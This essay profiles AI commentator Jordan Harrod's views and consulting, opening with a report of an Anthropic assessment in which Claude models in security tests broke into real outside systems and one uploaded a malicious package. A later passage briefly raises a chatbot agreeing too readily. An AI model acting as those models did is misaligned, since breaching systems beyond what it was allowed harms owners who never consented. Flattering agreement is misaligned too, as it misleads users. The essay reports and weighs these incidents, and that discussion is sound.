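The two kinds of risk became harder to separate in 2026. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, but still judged the behavior misaligned because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

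These break-ins were present harms, since they affected systems whose owners had not agreed to take part. They were also small-scale examples of the failure that Kokotajlo and Soares describe. Soares had told Clearer Thinking that an AI trying to escape from the lab "definitely isn't close to succeeding", and the incidents do not refute him, because people had left the connection open. But Narayanan's 2024 remark that AI systems lacked even a toddler's flexibility is hard to reconcile with models that can break into a working computer system.

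Someone who puts present harms first can reply that a company ran a dangerous test carelessly, and that rules on isolating tests, reporting accidents and paying for damage would cover it without any theory of superintelligence. Narayanan's view that governance matters more than the technology's behavior explains the open connection well, but not why the models carried on when there were signs that the targets were real.

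Someone more worried about extinction can reply that people were able to investigate and correct these failures because the models didn't resist. The manufacturer of the health care algorithm could likewise change its target once researchers pointed out that it was pursuing the wrong one, as an unaligned superintelligence might. Fixing harms as they appear only works while the system doesn't resist correction. This is a good reason to prepare early, although four incidents in tests are little evidence of how likely the worst outcome is.

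People who disagree about extinction can still support the same rules. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter asking for the means to control the pace of AI development. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz wanted more openness about existential risk but still counted the decision not to spell out that risk among the letter's key moves.

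Some of Harrod's remedies would help more than others with this newer kind of harm. Ownership law would not stop a model from breaking into a company's systems, and a list of the model's training data would do little. Public pressure could help more if it called for disclosure of what models do in tests, including the tests that go wrong.

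## What changed in her position after ChatGPT?

ChatGPT changed how Harrod works. She took up language models for everyday writing and planning, stopped using them for about six months, and then returned with rules for using them that she now teaches to paying clients. She also began to talk more about the tools people choose for themselves. It is unclear whether her beliefs about catastrophic risk changed, because there are no known statements from her on the subject before ChatGPT.

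### Interviews in 2023

Zenon interviewed Harrod on video after her talk on AI literacy at Jasper's conference in early 2023. They discussed what worried and excited her about generative AI, how the industry might handle regulation that year, and what responsible use might soon look like. The post accompanying the video lists these topics but not her answers.

On 1 May she was a guest on a podcast for teachers from PocketLab, a company that makes science sensors. According to the summary of the episode, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Your Classroom with Jordan Harrod* (2023), she and the host discussed how ChatGPT works, how accurate it is, and what students should use it for or avoid. They also discussed artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. This is the earliest known case of Harrod discussing the kind of AI that worries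 people like Kokotajlo, though the host may have brought it up. The summary doesn't include her opinion of artificial general intelligence or her advice to teachers.

Her fullest interview that year was *Jordan Harrod on using AI to do the work you don't want*, which Dropbox published on 11 July 2023. She was using a lot of AI by then. She turned to Notion AI or ChatGPT when she got stuck on a script, and she edited some videos in Descript, which could correct a misspoken phrase using a copy of her voice. She had also planned a trip to London with AI.

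She still refused to call AI a collaborator, because "you collaborate with people, and you use tools". She complained about companies that have an "AI hammer" and look for problems to hit with it. She preferred Parfait, which makes custom wigs for Black women and uses AI to match skin tone and fit. She said businesses should start from a human goal and not rearrange their work just because GPT-6 has come out. GPT-6 was hypothetical at the time, but OpenAI has since released it.

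### The six-month break

In March 2025 Harrod told AI6P that she had "essentially stopped using AI for, like, six months, in, I guess, 2023". She disliked the content she was making and did not know whether the opinions in it were hers. She wanted to work out what problems she had and what she thought before using AI in her work again.

The break probably began after the Dropbox interview, in which she described her AI tools in the present tense. If so, it started in the second half of 2023 and may have continued into 2024. She was unsure of the year.

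Harrod mentioned the break to show how overwhelming the field had become, even for someone who worked in it. In 2023 she had described OpenAI as announcing something every other week, and a YouTuber who has to comment on each announcement has little time to form a view. Drafting with a chatbot may have made her doubt her opinions, though she did not blame the tools. She had told Dropbox that she usually disliked what the software generated, but that once she knew what she didn't want, she could start writing. Even a rejected draft can influence what a writer says, because the writer ends up arguing with it.

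Harrod also cut back on making videos at some point. She told AI6P that she then stopped working with her video editor, mostly for financial reasons. Her YouTube channel had 88,800 subscribers in April 2026, only about 27% more than in August 2021. The AI boom evidently did not bring her a much larger audience there, though she also posts on TikTok and Instagram.

She turned the break into a service. In her "3-month AI rebrand", she takes individual clients through a shorter version of what she did, so that they can decide where they want AI in their lives. For companies, she turns the same process into written guidelines and staff training. She told the story of the break while describing this service, so the story is also an advertisement. She may have drawn some of its lessons later, though that is no reason to doubt that the break happened.

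### How she chooses tools

By March 2025 Harrod was using Claude almost every day and ChatGPT several times a week. To plan her week, she talked into her phone for fifteen or twenty minutes about each area of her life, then had a model pull the tasks out of the transcript. She has ADHD and said her brain runs faster than she can write. She thinks of AI partly as an assistive device. She also pointed out that, as a Black, queer, autistic woman with chronic health problems, she is close to being the person AI could harm most.

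She told AI6P that a tool has to pass three tests:

- **Ethics.** If something about the tool makes her uncomfortable, she won't use it.
- **Usefulness.** It has to fit how she works and solve a problem she really has.
- **"Vibes".** She has to enjoy using it. She loves Claude's tone and finds ChatGPT's annoying.

She had hardly tried Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which she said was "more of an Elon thing than anything".

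The ethics test is hard for anyone else to apply because it depends on what makes Harrod uncomfortable. She regularly uses products from companies that keep their training data secret, although she wants them to disclose it, so in practice she can only use the test to judge which tools are worse than others. Her interviewer credited Claude for being certified under ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly, but according to a footnote to the interview, the certificate may not prove much about how Anthropic sourced its data.

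"Vibes" are a poor way to judge a chatbot because a company can design a pleasant tone without making the answers right. Harrod described taking a half-forgotten idea back to Claude, which told her it was probably correct. Claude may have been right, but a chatbot that agrees too readily would have given the same answer.

Harrod records client meetings with Granola, a notetaker that she said keeps everything on her own computer, and she tells clients about it. But she often uploads the transcripts to Claude or ChatGPT afterward, so the clients' words still leave her computer.

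### Pictures and prose

Harrod's attitude to AI images has changed most clearly since 2023. She told Dropbox that year that she hoped AI would help people who don't normally draw get into graphic design, and mentioned copyright as an underlying issue. By 2025 copyright had become a reason for her to avoid generated images. She said it wasn't right for her to generate a video from other people's artistic work, and that if she used generated pictures, they would come from a company that pays the artists and has their consent, as she believed Adobe did. She also thought AI video looked bad, in a "shiny" way she couldn't explain, and would rather pay for something better. Her practice may have changed less than her emphasis, because the image tools she described in 2023 mostly removed things from her own thumbnails.

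She is more relaxed about text. For a newsletter, she dictates her thoughts, has software transcribe them, and gives the transcript to Claude with detailed instructions to keep her voice. She then opens a blank page beside the result and writes her own version. A note at the bottom of each newsletter explains how she used AI. Her main concern is whether a writer is exploiting "someone else's work and someone else's voice". She rules out newsletters written entirely by ChatGPT.

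This is a sensible rule about the finished newsletter, but it doesn't cover how the model learned to write. Language models learn from other people's prose much as image generators learn from other people's pictures, so an objection to training without consent applies to Claude too. Harrod could answer that she starts from her own words and ends with her own draft, while someone who asks for a picture contributes only a sentence. That is a real difference in what the user takes, but it changes nothing for the people whose work went into the training.

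### From 30 tools to six

Harrod said people are often confused that someone with her public profile also helps companies adopt AI. She answers that she often tells clients to use much less of it. One recent client had eight employees using 30 tools between them, and she told them they could get by with six tools.

She starts by asking employees what they already do. Many use AI without telling their managers, and companies usually treat this "shadow AI" as a legal risk. Harrod understands why, but she thinks it also shows which tools solve a real problem, which managers won't learn if they choose a product and impose it on everyone. Her own use of voice cloning in 2023 fits this approach because it saved her from re-recording a sentence, whereas the cloned presentations at her friend's company only made extra work.

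The example supports her advice to begin with the problem, and six tools are easier to check for privacy and cost than 30. But a company can cut most of its subscriptions and still use AI as much as before. Harrod didn't say how the client did afterwards.

### Her criticism of people who reject AI

Harrod told AI6P that much of her work consists of "being the queen of nuance", and that people who are very anti-AI frustrate her. In her experience, those with the most black-and-white opinions tend not to follow what is happening. She thinks opting out is "almost worse" if it means ignoring the field, because people can't change it without knowing what they could change. She also thinks blanket opposition can quickly become ableist, since some disabled people rely on these tools.

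Her argument works against people who want to change AI but won't learn about it. It is weaker against someone who simply doesn't want to use a chatbot and leaves the campaigning to others. The AI literacy study she recalled also counts against her impression. If knowledge makes people more critical of AI, some of the people who reject it will be among the best informed.

Harrod took seriously the ethical reasons for refusing to use AI when discussing research showing that women use it less than men, partly because they have more ethical concerns. She thought it absurd to respond by encouraging women to use unethical technology. She added that women often have less time to experiment because they do more of the housework, which she recalled as about seven more hours a week.

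Early in 2026, Harrod offered an eight-week course for people stressed about AI and admitted that she had never been more stressed about it herself. She counted workers who refuse AI tools and communities that oppose data center developers among the year's good news. She viewed refusal more favorably than she had in 2025, but this doesn't contradict her earlier complaint, because people who organize against a data center have usually learned what it would do.

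### Energy and water

Harrod also wants more nuance on climate. In March 2025 she was making a video with another YouTuber, since released as "Should I Feel Guilty Using AI?" She said that most studies of AI's energy use are partly guesswork because companies don't publish the figures.

When TikTok users accuse her of harming the planet by using AI to brainstorm, she replies that an average day on TikTok, about an hour, uses as much energy as roughly a hundred ChatGPT queries. She called the numbers behind this "wonky". If they are roughly right, the comparison is a fair reply to someone who objects to her personal use while scrolling TikTok themselves. It is little help in judging the total effect of training and running AI for everyone, or the effect on a town whose water a data center uses. Harrod is aware of these limits, and when commenters tell her that evaporated water comes back as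 rain, she points out that it may not fall where people need it.

### "AI alignment consultant"

While still a doctoral candidate, Harrod called herself an "AI Alignment Consultant" on a website where people book calls with experts. AI safety researchers work on alignment by changing how they train and test models, but Harrod used the word for helping businesses and creators set up AI that fits their values and serves their goals, "not the other way around". In *Make AI Work for You*, an advertisement written ahead of 2025, she likewise offered tools that "align with" a client's values.

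Both meanings concern whether a system does what people want. But choosing between Claude and ChatGPT for a small company does not change what either model would do if it became far more capable, so the title is not evidence that Harrod works on catastrophic risk or worries about it.

Much of her consulting has little to do with ethics either. Her freelance portfolio, *Strategic AI Consulting and Technical Writing Services*, lists advising an AI-driven finance news site on its app features and on how to divide its customers into groups. She also wrote a manual for an AI product.

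### Her ties to Google

Harrod's profiles list YouTube, Google and the Gates Foundation among the organizations she has worked with. She told AI6P that she gets early access to most versions of Gemini, Google's AI model, because she knows people at Google DeepMind. Google also owns YouTube, which hosts her channel.

These ties matter most when she compares products or discusses what Google should do. A commentator who hopes to keep her access and friends at a company may go easy on it without meaning to. The interview shows no sign of this. She mentioned her early access just after calling Gemini "a little bit wonky", and she praised Claude instead. None of her profiles lists Anthropic, which makes Claude, as a client. But she did not mention her work for Google and YouTube in the interview, so someone who heard nothing else would know about only part of the relationship.

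The ties matter much less for claims that anyone can check, such as what Obermeyer and colleagues found in the health care algorithm. Her consulting income in general is probably a stronger reason for caution. Her moderate position could easily be right, but it also brings in clients, since people who think AI is useless or that nobody should use it won't hire her.

By November 2026, Harrod was charging $350 for an hour-long session called *1-on-1 AI Clarity Hour with Jordan* and promising a clearer picture "without the hype or the panic". She tells clients she brings "a PhD in medical AI", a loose description of her doctorate in medical engineering and medical physics. In shorter $140 sessions, she advises on AI governance and teaches people to use Claude. She also offers to tell clients "what to stop worrying about and what to actually pay attention to", but the booking page doesn't specify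 which worries she means.
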